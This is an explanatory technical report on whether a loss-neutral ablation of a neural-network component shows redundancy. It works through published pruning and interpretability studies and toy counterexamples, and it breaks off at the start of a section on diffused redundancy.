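# Functional redundancy in neural networks: what it shows when removing a component leaves the loss unchanged

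## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

A neural network is functionally redundant if it has parts it can do without. The term usually implies that other parts do the same job. Researchers mostly infer redundancy by switching off one part of a trained network and measuring performance again. If performance doesn't change, they call the part redundant. But the experiment tests only one part at a time, and redundancy in the usual sense involves at least two. How well the result supports a claim of redundancy therefore depends on what the experiment measures and what "redundant" means.

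### Networks, losses and ablations

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. Its weights, a long list of numbers, determine which function it is, and training adjusts them. The notation $f_\theta(x)$ means the output on input $x$ when the weights are $\theta$. The smallest working part is the neuron, which multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function.

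Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also contain attention heads. At each position in a text, a head takes a weighted average of information from the positions available to it, giving the most weight to those it scores as most relevant. Each layer runs several heads in parallel and adds their output to the residual stream, a running vector at each position from which later layers take their input. Because these updates are additive, a researcher can remove one head's contribution without changing those of the other heads in the layer. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that additivity is weaker than linearity, and removing a contribution need not shift the final output by a fixed amount.

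In this report, a component is any part of a network that one can intervene on separately: a neuron, a head, a layer, or a weight set (a group of weights, or a direction in the space of weights, treated as one unit). The boundaries between components are partly a choice. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the mechanisms inside networks, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn that networks do not naturally divide into neurons and heads, since a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated features.

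The loss measures how badly a network does. For a dataset $D$ of $n$ inputs $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, it is an average of the penalties $\ell$ on the individual examples:

$$L_D(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something that carries no information about the current input, or the wrong information, while the rest of the network runs as before. The replacement is commonly zero, the component's average output over a dataset, or its output on another input drawn at random (resampling). The choice can change the result. Zero is the simplest, but the component's output may never be zero in normal use. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) gives this as the reason for preferring the average.

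If $f_{-c}$ is the network with component $c$ ablated, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta_D(c) = L_D(f_{-c}) - L_D(f).$$

*Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes this comparison of performance with and without a component as a common measure of the component's importance. An ablation is loss-neutral on $D$ when $\Delta_D(c)$ lies within a stated tolerance of zero. It is output-neutral on a set of inputs when it leaves the output unchanged for every input in the set. Output-neutrality is the stronger condition, because the average loss can stay the same while individual outputs change.

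### Where the inference came from

The habit of calling a component redundant because its removal does no harm comes largely from pruning, which means deleting parts of a trained network to make it smaller and faster. LeCun and colleagues were working on pruning by 1990, and Hassibi and Stork by 1993. An engineer who prunes a network only needs to know that the smaller network still works, not why the deleted part was dispensable.

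A second motive came from neuroscience, where researchers have long studied damage to find out what a part of the brain contributes. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, applied this method to image classifiers. They deleted neurons one at a time and in increasingly large groups, and measured importance by the drop in performance. Neurons with an easily readable preference, such as for pictures of cats, were no more important than neurons with no obvious preference. Networks that did well on unseen images also withstood deletion better than networks that had memorised their training images.

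Researchers still cite the numbers from two 2019 papers on attention heads. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) studied an English-to-French translation model and BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge how one sentence relates to another. They replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros. The intact translation model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. In its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, only 8 of 96 heads changed the score by a statistically significant amount when zeroed, and for half of those the score went up. Michel et al. concluded that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model".

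Fewer heads are dispensable when several are removed together. Michel and colleagues removed heads jointly from across the whole network, starting with those they estimated to matter least. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance fell sharply, even though more than nine in ten encoder heads were dispensable one at a time. Most layers still worked with a single head, but leaving only one head in the last layer that connects the translation model's encoder and decoder lowered its score by at least 13.5 BLEU points. Michel and colleagues cautioned that their test sets were specific and rather small. As a partial check, they repeated the test on data from other domains, and the effects of removing a given head on the two datasets correlated at above 0.5.

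Voita, Talbot and colleagues pruned heads more drastically in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019). They multiplied each encoder head's output by a gate and added a penalty for each open gate, so that further training would close as many as possible. On one English-to-Russian dataset, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the BLEU score by 0.15. On a simpler dataset of film subtitles, removing all but 4 lowered it by 0.25. The heads that remained longest had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or to a verb's subject.

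Unlike plain deletion, this procedure kept changing the encoder's weights while the gates closed, so the surviving heads could take over work that the closed ones had done. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder, the other half of the model, to stop functions from moving there, but nothing stopped them from moving within the encoder. The result shows that training can turn the full model into a much smaller one of nearly equal quality. It is weaker evidence that 38 heads contributed nothing, or nothing unique, in the original model.

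Later summaries tend to drop such qualifications. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites both papers for the finding that many heads can be removed with little effect on performance, and describes this as "indicating redundancy". Kadem and Zheng credit Michel and colleagues with revealing "massive redundancy". The inference is better supported in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), which studies a simplified mathematical model of attention. The number of hidden features, $F$, is known in advance because the features are part of the model's design. With $H$ heads, roughly $H - F$ (about five, for eight heads and three features) can be removed without significant loss, provided one rescales the remaining output to keep its overall size. Nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model, so its surplus heads can't be counted this way.

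### Three claims in one

The statement that harmless removal shows redundancy contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. If ablating a component is loss-neutral, another component does the same job.
2. If two components do the same job, ablating either one is loss-neutral.
3. Passing the ablation test is all there is to knowing that two components do the same job.

The first two run in opposite directions, and a network could satisfy one while violating the other. Someone relies on the first when they see that removing a head does no harm and conclude that another head compensates for it. Kadem and Zheng rely on the second when they observe that, if components A and B implement the same function, removing either has a small effect and removing both has a large one. The third is about what researchers can know, and it could be false even if the other two held in every network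 examined.

Loss-neutrality is a property of one component, given the rest of the network, a dataset, a replacement value and a tolerance. The expression $\Delta_D(c)$ refers to no component other than $c$. Doing the same job, however, is a symmetric relation between two components, so if $a$ does the same job as $b$, then $b$ does the same job as $a$. A near-zero $\Delta_D(a)$ does not identify such a $b$ or show that one exists. To get from the property to the relation, a researcher must assume that $a$ was doing something the network needed on this dataset. If that is true and performance holds after the removal, something else must be meeting the need. The ablation result alone does not establish this assumption, because removing a component that did nothing useful would give the same result.

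Voita and colleagues report both kinds of evidence. Before pruning anything, they compared where each head attended with the grammatical structure of the sentences, and found several heads that seemed to track the same grammatical relation. That comparison bears directly on whether two heads do the same job, although it covers only where the heads attend, not what they pass on. The pruning experiment bears on how many heads the model can do without.

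The ordinary word "redundant" covers at least four situations, which call for separate names:

- A component is *removable* if ablating it is loss-neutral.
- It is *duplicated* if another component computes the same function of the input and affects the output in the same way.
- It is *backed up* if another component, which contributes little in the intact network, takes over when the first one goes. *The Hydra Effect* reports behaviour of this kind in language models, where a later layer of heads appears to take over from an ablated one.
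- It is *replaceable* if another component, suitably rescaled, restores the output when put in its place.

Only the first of these leaves out any second component.

### Two meanings of "redundant"

In a forum exchange under a March 2023 post, two careful people agreed on the facts but differed widely over the word "redundancy". The post, Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, examines Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). This method uses no labelled examples. It searches a language model's activations, the numbers its components produce on a given input, for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. On a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, CCS reached 92% accuracy. Roger deleted the direction it had found, ran the search again and got 91%. He went on to find twenty such directions, all at right angles to one another, with only a slight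 decline in average accuracy.

When Roger instead removed the single direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance, even for classifiers trained with labels. He concluded that the many good directions did not reflect any "intrinsic redundancy", because one direction contained all the information a linear classifier could use.

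Alex Mennen, commenting on the post, disagreed. Mennen's example was a list of $n$ numbers, each equal to the same quantity $X$ plus a tiny independent error. The list is highly redundant, since each entry alone gives $X$ almost exactly, but subtracting the list's average from every entry removes all information about $X$. Roger replied with a simpler case, in which positive examples all sit at $(1, \dots, 1)$ and negative ones at $(-1, \dots, -1)$. He was willing to call this "correlation redundancy", since any one coordinate is enough to classify the points, but he had meant to deny "ablation redundancy", in which the information survives the removal of any single direction.

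Mennen replied that ablation redundancy measures the nonlinearity of the feature rather than redundancy. Suppose the feature is linear, $f(x) = v \cdot x + c$, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the data. If we remove the direction $\Sigma v$, every remaining direction $w$ is orthogonal to it, so the covariance of $w \cdot x$ with the feature is $w^{\top}\Sigma v = 0$, and no linear function of what is left correlates with $f$. In the two-dimensional version of Roger's example, with positive and negative points equally common, every entry of $\Sigma$ is 1, so taking $v = (1, 0)$ gives $\Sigma v = (1, 1)$, the diagonal. For any linear feature, removing one direction is therefore enough to eliminate all linear correlation with it, however many copies of the information the data contain. Roger agreed that high ablation redundancy requires a nonlinear feature, but saw no reason not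 to call it redundancy, since one dictionary meaning of "redundant" is "able to be omitted without loss of meaning or function".

Mennen then gave an example of the opposite kind. Let $x$ and $y$ be independent standard normal variables, and let the feature be $x^2 + y^2$. The best guess for an observer who sees only $x$ is $x^2 + 1$, with a mean squared error of 2. If $x$ is deleted and the observer sees only $y$, the error is still 2, but the contribution of $x^2$ is gone, and $y$ carries no information about it. In Mennen's terms, what is left contributes the same amount as what was removed without being redundant with it. Each of the two examples therefore counts as redundancy under one definition but not the other.

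| Data | Effect of deletion | Redundant as "can be omitted"? | Redundant as "holds the same information"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$; the feature is the sign | Removing the diagonal destroys everything | No | Yes |
| Independent $x$ and $y$; the feature is $x^2 + y^2$ | Removing $x$ leaves $y$, which predicts equally well | Yes | No |

In the first sense, a component is redundant if it can be omitted without harm. This matches the dictionary definition, anyone can test it, and it is what matters for pruning. A researcher who uses the word this way can call a head redundant without implying that any other head resembles it, and so need not defend claim 1. The result does depend on what is omitted. In the first row of the table, deleting either coordinate does no harm, but deleting the diagonal destroys performance.

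In the second meaning, redundancy is a fact about what the parts compute or contain. A claim of this kind should tell us more, including some idea of why the loss held and what would happen if a second part were removed too, but anyone who makes it has to say what counts as computing the same thing. In reply to Roger, one of the developers of CCS suggested a modest standard, that the twenty directions are equivalent for practical purposes if they sort statements into roughly the same true and false groups. Sharkey and colleagues set a more demanding standard for understanding a network in general, which they define as using knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals. Claim 3 looks plausible under the first standard and much less so under the second, because an ablation score covers only the inputs in the dataset.

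## Why removing a component can leave the loss unchanged

We can use a network small enough to check by hand to test claim 1, that when ablating a component leaves the loss unchanged, another component does the same job. The input $x$ is 0 or 1, equally often. The target is $x$, and the loss is the squared difference between output and target, averaged over the two inputs. Unless stated otherwise, the network's output is the sum of its components' outputs, and ablating a component sets its output to zero.

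### Five networks that survive a removal

Removing a component can leave the loss unchanged because the component is *inert*, meaning that it contributes nothing to the output on the data tested. For example, a network might have two components, $B = x$ and $A = \max(0, x - 1)$. If no input in the data exceeds 1, $A$ is always 0 and $B$ produces the whole output. Removing $A$ then changes nothing, but $B$ isn't duplicating $A$'s function, since $A$ has none on these data.

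Now let $A$ and $B$ both equal $x$, and let the output be their capped sum, $\min(1, A + B)$. When $x = 1$, the sum is 2, which the cap reduces to 1. Without $A$, the sum is 1, so the output is still 1. $A$ is a *saturated duplicate*, and claim 1 is right here because $B$ computes the same function, affects the output in the same way, and is enough by itself.

The average loss can also stay the same while every output changes. Suppose the targets are 0 when $x = 0$ and 1 when $x = 1$. $B$ gives 0.2 and 1 on these inputs, and $A$ adds $-0.2$ and $+0.2$. The intact network outputs 0 and 1.2, so it is off by 0.2 only when $x = 1$. Without $A$ it outputs 0.2 and 1, so it is off by 0.2 only when $x = 0$. The mean squared error is $0.2^2 / 2 = 0.02$ either way. In this case of *offsetting errors*, nothing else does what $A$ does, but $A$ lowers the loss on one input by as much as it raises it on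 the other.

Some components act as *backups*, changing their output to compensate when another component is removed. Let the input $x$ be 0 or 1, with $A = x$ and $C = x(1 - A)$. In the intact network, $C$ is always 0. Setting $A$ to zero makes $C$ equal to $x$, which leaves the output unchanged.

In the final example, the output is the sum of $A = x$, $A' = -x$ and $B = x$. Removing $A$ alone leaves an output of 0, and removing $A'$ alone leaves $2x$; either removal raises the loss from 0 to 0.5. Removing both leaves the loss at 0 because they are a *cancelling pair*, whose outputs always sum to zero. A researcher who treated $A$ and $A'$ as one component would therefore find it removable, even though it has no counterpart elsewhere in the network. $A$ computes the same function as $B$ but is not removable on its own.

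| Case | Removed | Outputs for $x = 0, 1$, before | Outputs after | Loss before and after | Does another component do the same job in the intact network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | $A$ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | No |
| Saturated duplicate | $A$ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | Yes, $B$ |
| Offsetting errors | $A$ | 0, 1.2 | 0.2, 1 | 0.02 | No |
| Backup | $A$ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | No, $C$ does it only afterwards |
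| Cancelling pair | $A$ and $A'$ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | No |

Claim 1 is therefore false as a general rule. Comparing outputs on each input, instead of averaging the loss, exposes only the case of offsetting errors, because the other four removals leave the outputs unchanged too. To tell those four apart, a researcher needs more information, such as what happens when $B$ is also removed.

### Prunable units and redundant units

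Trained networks contain versions of these cases. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2021) examined why image classifiers don't lose accuracy when they are widened by adding units (neurons or image filters) to each layer. It found two kinds of dispensable unit and defined them separately.

A set of units is *prunable* if deleting it leaves a narrower network that computes approximately the same function across the data. Like output-neutrality, this is stricter than keeping the average score. Redundancy here describes how the units in a layer relate to one another. It is measured by recording the activity of every unit in the layer on every test image and finding the largest set of units whose activities are linearly independent. The remaining units are *redundant* because the activity of each is a weighted sum of the activities of others. A redundant unit doesn't have to duplicate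 another unit, since it may be a mixture of ten others. Removing it without changing the network's output may also require adjusting the outgoing weights of the units that stay.

Casper and colleagues proved by construction that a unit can be prunable without being redundant. They start with a narrow network whose last hidden layer has activities $u$ and whose output is $\theta^{\top}u$, where $\theta$ is the vector of output weights. They then double the layer by adding units $v$ whose activities are orthogonal to $u$ and to one another across the data, and give these units outgoing weights of zero. The new units are prunable because the output is still $\theta^{\top}u$, but they are not redundant because their activities are orthogonal to those of every other unit in the layer. This is a version of the inert case in which the units are active but nothing downstream uses their activity.

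If the new units are instead exact copies of $u$, again with outgoing weights of zero, they are both prunable and redundant. Removing them leaves the loss unchanged because their outgoing weights are zero, not because they are copies, and this would hold whatever they computed. So a removable unit's close resemblance to another unit does not prove that the other unit compensates for its removal. The paper also constructs the reverse case, in which copied units are not prunable because the two copies have large outgoing weights of opposite sign.

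To measure prunability in trained networks, the researchers deleted increasing numbers of random units and counted the test images whose predicted label stayed the same. They estimated what share of units they could delete before 20% of the labels changed, and kept the best of three random draws. To measure redundancy, they used principal component analysis to find the smallest number of directions that account for 95% of the variation in a layer's activity, and counted the units beyond that number as redundant.

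They applied both measures to networks from a quarter to four times the standard width, and reported the average factor by which the number of each kind of unit grew when the width doubled. A factor above 2 means that kind of unit makes up a growing share of the network. In networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the factor ranged from 3.15 to 3.86 for prunable units but only from 1.79 to 2.20 for redundant ones. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, across two architectures with either correct or random labels, the ranges overlapped, at 1.97 to 2.69 for prunable units and 2.21 to 2.59 for redundant ones.

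A comparison of networks that differed only in their starting weights shows more clearly that resistance to random deletion and correlation between units are separate properties. With a small initial spread of weights, widening the network AlexNet made it much more resistant to deletion but only slightly increased the correlations between units. With a large initial spread, widening it increased resistance much less and correlations much more. Accuracy held up in both cases. Using the ablation results to infer how much the units overlapped would therefore have ranked these networks in the wrong order.

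These figures describe whole networks, and a tolerance of one changed label in five is generous. Casper and colleagues also treated each location in an image as a separate unit when measuring prunability but not when measuring redundancy. The trends with width are therefore more informative than comparing the totals.

### Connections that do nothing and connections that do harm

Inert components can result from a shortage of room as well as from surplus width. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic interpretability researchers Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and about 2.9 million parameters. They then rewrote it as a network of direct connections, or virtual weights, each giving the effect of one unit on another through the residual stream. The units are the 4,096 tokens (words and word fragments)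 in the model's vocabulary, the positions in the text, 4,096 features that approximate what the layer's neurons do, and the logits, the scores that the model converts into a probability for each possible next token.

The rewritten model has about 331 million virtual weights, which all pass through a residual stream only 256 numbers wide. Training can't set so many connections independently, so some end up with values that serve no purpose. Turner and his co-authors call connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, and use two measurements to find them.

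*Effectiveness* is the size of a weight's effect on the model's output, whether good or bad. If $a$ is the vector of the weight's contributions to the logits and $p$ the vector of output probabilities, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[a^{\top} F a\big], \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top},$$

where the average runs over the training text and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to small changes in the logits. The result estimates how far the output distribution would move if the weight were absent. For a weight $w$ that feeds the logit of a single token $j$, the formula reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2} w^2\, \mathbb{E}[s^2 p_j (1 - p_j)]$, where $s$ is the activity of the unit at the other end. The factor $p_j(1 - p_j)$ matters a great deal. A connection to a token with probability 0.5 scores 2,500 times as high as an equally large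 connection to a token with probability 0.0001.

*Helpfulness* is the average change in loss when a weight is ablated, which is $\Delta_D(c)$ for a single connection. It is positive if the weight lowers the average loss and negative if the weight raises it. A weight with no effect on the output has zero helpfulness, but one that does affect the output can also have a helpfulness near zero, as $A$ does in the network with offsetting errors.

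In one example, the model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which "E" follows "IN", yet the largest direct connection from the token "IN" to any logit favours "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever the connection changes the output, it makes the prediction slightly worse. The effect is tiny because other parts of the model keep the probability of "utions" close to zero. The connection is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from the same token. Removing it would leave the loss unchanged within any ordinary tolerance, but this would not show redundancy, because the connection has no useful function for another part of the model to duplicate.

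Low effectiveness can also have another explanation, because the factor $p_j(1 - p_j)$ is small when $p_j$ is close to 1 too. If two connections each push the correct token's probability almost to 1, neither makes much difference while the other is present, so both score low, as a saturated duplicate would. The training data rule this out for "utions", but nobody has checked whether it applies to most of the other 331 million weights.

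Weights with low scores are common. Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text the model had not seen. The intact model's loss on this text is 3.38 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Removing 45% of the weights raised the loss by 0.0001 nats, removing 70% by 0.0107, and removing 85% by 0.0702. Because these weights were removed together, they were not compensating much for one another, although the remaining weights may have compensated for some of them.

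In the same study, 47.6% of a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights had positive average helpfulness. If that estimate is roughly right, keeping only 30% of the weights discards many that help a little, but the resulting increase in loss is small enough to fall within the 0.01-nat tolerance. Removing virtual weights is also less practical than ordinary pruning, because each one is a product of the model's actual matrices, and deleting it does not correspond to any edit of the original parameters.

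The averages also hide variation between texts. For 100 of the sampled weights, Turner and colleagues plotted the change in loss separately for each batch of 16,384 tokens. The loss typically rose on some batches and fell on others, even for weights that clearly helped on average. Few of these weights are likely to balance as exactly as $A$ does in the toy network, but a weight in this model normally helps on some inputs and hurts on others, which is what offsetting errors require.

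They also found a close match for the cancelling pair. One feature responds to line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive incoming connections come from positions in the text. Information about position reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and the two inputs almost cancel. A line fitted to one against the other has a slope of $-0.993$, so their sum is roughly constant. Someone who studied only the direct route would wrongly conclude that the feature depends on position. The researchers inferred the cancellation from measured activity and did not ablate the two routes. Judging from the toy network, replacing both inputs with their averages should change little, while replacing only one should make the feature respond to position.

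### How the replacement value changes the result

In the toy networks so far, ablation meant setting a component to zero. Other replacements give different losses:

| Case | Intact | Zero | Average value | Value from a random input | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Saturated duplicate | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Offsetting errors | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
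| Backup | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cancelling pair, both from the same input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Surprisingly, the saturated duplicate is the only real duplicate among the five rows, yet it fails the test when $A$ is replaced with its average, which many researchers prefer to zero. That average is 0.5. When $x = 0$, both copies should output 0, but the replacement adds 0.5 to the output, and $B$ cannot cancel it. The extra loss comes from the inserted value rather than from the removal of $A$.

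Li and Janson call these two effects spoofing and deletion. Deletion is the loss of whatever the component's output conveyed about the current input. Spoofing happens when the replacement makes later components treat the input as a different one, or leaves them with a combination of signals that never arose in training. To measure a component's importance one wants the deletion effect alone, and their method, optimal ablation, reduces the spoofing as far as a constant replacement can. It replaces the output of component $A$ with the constant

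$$a^{*} = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big),$$

where $M(X)$ is the intact model's output on input $X$, $M_A(X, a)$ is its output with $A$ held at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. There is no general formula for $a^{*}$, so they start from the average and improve it by gradient descent.

No replacement that is independent of the input can produce a smaller gap than the best constant does. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is an average of the losses from the constants it might take, and an average can't be lower than the lowest of those losses. Zero, the component's mean output and its output on a random input are all replacements of this kind, so any loss they add beyond the optimal gap is spoofing.

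How much the loss rises when a component is removed depends heavily on what replaces its output. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on sentences in which it must work out which of two people receives something. Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest loss. For the median attention head or block of neurons, this raised the loss 11.1% as much as replacing the output with zero, 33.0% as much as using its average, and 17.7% as much as using its value on another input. So at least two thirds of a typical component's apparent importance under those other methods came from the replacement value. Many components whose removal raises the loss in an ordinary ablation test on this task would come much closer to leaving it unchanged in an optimal one.

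Optimal ablation also differs from the usual test by comparing the ablated model with the intact model's predictions, not with the correct answers. In the example of offsetting errors, the best constant for $A$ when measured against the targets is $-0.1$, which gives a loss of 0.01, and the network seems better off without $A$. Measured against the intact network's outputs, the best constant is 0 and the gap is 0.04, so $A$ no longer appears removable. The comparison does not help with the saturated duplicate, the inert component or the backup, which all have an optimal gap of zero. Optimal ablation shows more accurately what the model can do without, but it doesn't show why the model can do without it.

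The effect of the replacement value also varies between models. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama replaced a random half of the individual numbers inside attention heads in four transformers with zero, the average, the most common value (the "peak"), or values the model produced on random inputs. In Mistral 7B, a language model, the loss rose from 1.89 to 2.35 with the peak, 2.43 with the average, 2.49 with zero, and between 4.52 and 5.88 with values from random inputs. In an image model, zero, the average and the peak were statistically indistinguishable. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, values from random tokens did worse than the other three when half the numbers were replaced but better when 90% were.

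### Null results in a model of gene activity

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, February 2026) shows how easily null results can be read as evidence of redundancy. The study examined Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. Biologists sometimes read its attention weights as a map of which genes regulate which. To test this, Kendiukhov took 280 genes that experimenters had suppressed in one human cell line and used the attention between each of them and every other gene to predict which genes' activity would change. The intact model achieved an AUROC of 0.704. AUROC is the probability that a gene that changed scores higher than one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

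Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 attention heads by how well they recovered known regulatory relationships, and zeroed the best ones. The score was 0.704 without the top 5 or the top 10 heads, 0.703 without the top 20, and 0.701 without the top 50. None of the drops was statistically significant. Removing all 18 heads in layer 14 made no difference, and neither did removing the blocks of neurons in layers 13 to 15. Kendiukhov also checked six of the interventions and found that each one changed the model's internal activity and logits. Kendiukhov concludes that the null results reflect "genuine functional redundancy" and describes the pattern as distributed.

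The check rules out only the possibility that the six interventions had no effect anywhere in the model. It doesn't show that the ablated components had any bearing on the score. Several results, including those for removing layer 14's heads and the neurons in layers 13 to 15, were identical to the baseline, with a reported difference of 0.0000. The baseline of 0.704 is also the score that Kendiukhov reports for attention weights read from layer 13, the study's main layer. If the ablated models were scored at that layer too, removing these components could not have changed the score, because they all come after the point of measurement (a layer's neurons act after its attention). This is an inference from the published numbers, but it would also explain why removing the neurons in layer 8, which come earlier, lowered the score by a significant 0.005.

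Removing heads may also worsen predictions for some genes and improve them for others, leaving the average score almost unchanged. The score is an AUROC averaged over 280 suppressed genes, and it depends only on the order in which the model ranks the other genes. Replacing the attention patterns of the top five heads with uniform attention changed the average by only 0.0004, but a gene-by-gene test found the shift statistically significant ($p = 0.004$). Kendiukhov also removed heads in groups, so opposing contributions within a group could have cancelled out without affecting the score.

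"Redundancy" normally suggests duplicates or backups, and the study has some evidence about both. Removing 50 heads at once would probably have lowered the score if those heads alone shared a job, so any duplicates or backups probably lie at least partly outside the group, though the study doesn't identify them. Its comparison with random heads is hard to interpret because removing 20 random heads lowered the score significantly, to 0.697, while removing 50 did not. Kendiukhov also notes that the study lacks a decisive positive control, a known regulatory relationship that the method demonstrably recovers, so the null results could be due to the test rather than the model.

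Another of the paper's findings suggests that the heads may have had little to contribute. The variation in a gene's activity from cell to cell, which can be measured without a neural network, predicted the affected genes with an AUROC of 0.881. A simple model that combined this variation with two other statistics for each gene reached 0.895, and adding Geneformer's attention scores lowered the AUROC by 0.0004.

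## Components that do the same job although neither can be removed

Claim 2 is that ablating either of two components with the same job leaves the loss unchanged. The cancelling pair is a counterexample, but it depends on a third component that counteracts the pair. The claim also fails in a more ordinary case, when two components each do part of a job and the network needs both parts.

### Twin neurons in an XOR network

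One small experiment produced such a pair by accident. The researchers trained networks to compute XOR, a function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two hidden neurons (neurons between the inputs and the output) are enough in theory, but networks with two usually stalled at 75% accuracy, classifying three of the four possible inputs correctly. With a third hidden neuron, the network reached 100% on the first training run, and it still classified every input correctly after the researchers deleted the middle neuron by hand.

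They then trained the larger network 20 times to see how often this happened. In about 70% of the runs it contained a smaller complete XOR network, so they could delete one hidden neuron without changing any classification. In at least one of the other runs, two hidden neurons computed the same logic function, and each supplied half of the weight going to the output neuron. Deleting one of them broke the classification, but doubling the outgoing weight of the other restored it.

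The evidence is thin. About six runs contained no smaller network, and the researchers describe twins in only one of them. They did not try larger networks. The loss generally stayed between 0.3 and 0.6, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50–50 every time, and they could not rule out a bug. The write-up appeared more than a year later, and its author warned that parts of it now seemed confused. Still, one clear counterexample refutes a general claim, and XOR has only four inputs to check.

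Whether one of two identical neurons can be removed depends on how far the next neuron's input can fall before its output changes, as a hand-built XOR network shows. NAND is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and OR is 0 only when both are 0. For the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the sum NAND + OR is 1, 2, 2 and 1, so an output neuron that fires when the sum exceeds a threshold between 1 and 2 computes XOR. Suppose two identical neurons compute OR, each with an outgoing weight of one half. Without one of them, the four sums are 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5. If the threshold is 1.25, the network still classifies all four inputs correctly. If it is 1.75, the network outputs 0 for everything and gets two of the four inputs wrong. The OR neurons are identical in both networks, which differ only in the output neuron's threshold. Some of the networks in the 70% may therefore have contained identical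 neurons too.

### The arithmetic of a shared load

The same thing happens without a threshold. Keep the input, target and loss of the earlier toy networks. Let $A = B = x$, and let the output be $(A + B)/2$. The intact network has a loss of 0. Without $A$, the output is $x/2$, which is wrong by 0.5 when $x = 1$, so the loss rises to $0.5^2/2 = 0.125$. Doubling $B$'s weight restores the output to $x$ and the loss to 0.

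Claim 2 still fails with a better replacement value. Replacing $A$ with its average of 0.5 gives outputs of 0.25 and 0.75 and a loss of 0.0625, the lowest any constant can achieve. $B$ still carries all the information about $x$, so the loss rises only because $B$'s outgoing weight is now too small.

With $n$ copies that each supply $1/n$ of the output, removing $k$ of them gives a loss of

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^2.$$

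Removing one copy of two raises the loss by 0.125, one of ten by 0.005, and one of a hundred by 0.00005. With a tolerance of 0.01, a single copy fails the removal test when the network has up to seven copies and passes when it has eight or more. The copies are exact duplicates in every case, so the result depends on the size of each copy's share. Kadem and Zheng expect that removing one of two equivalent components has only a small effect. This holds for the capped sum, where either component was enough alone, but not for an average of two.

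### Wide layers

Groups of neurons in image classifiers share work in a similar way. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept a random subset of the neurons in a network's last hidden layer and set the others to zero, without changing any weights. Accuracy on the training images stayed close to 100% with about 50 of 512 neurons for handwritten digits, 100 of 512 for CIFAR-10, and 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

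Above those sizes, subsets behaved like repeated measurements of one quantity. Doimo and colleagues compared each subset's test error with that of a large ensemble of networks, and found that the gap shrank with the square root of the number of neurons kept. Keeping four times as many neurons halved the gap, just as averaging four times as many independent measurements halves the expected error. A linear map could also reconstruct the whole layer from one subset almost perfectly, and the remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated. Doimo and colleagues call such subsets clones, although the similarity is between large groups and an individual neuron need not have a duplicate.

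These networks tolerated heavy deletion partly because the researchers measured classification error. A classifier gets the label right as long as the correct class has the highest score, and shrinking all the scores by the same factor doesn't change which is highest. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's score is higher by 4. The network gives it a probability of 0.98, for a loss of 0.018. If deleting half the neurons halves the gap to 2, the label stays the same, but the probability falls to 0.88 and the loss rises to 0.127. Removing neurons can therefore raise the loss without reducing accuracy, and we should expect this when many neurons each contribute part of the same score.

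Width alone did not produce clones. They did not appear in networks trained without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Doimo and colleagues also found none in a ResNet50 image classifier trained on ImageNet, even after widening its last layer to 8,192 neurons. That network still misclassified about 8% of its training images, and half of the layer's neurons were not enough to reconstruct the rest.

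### Diffused redundancy

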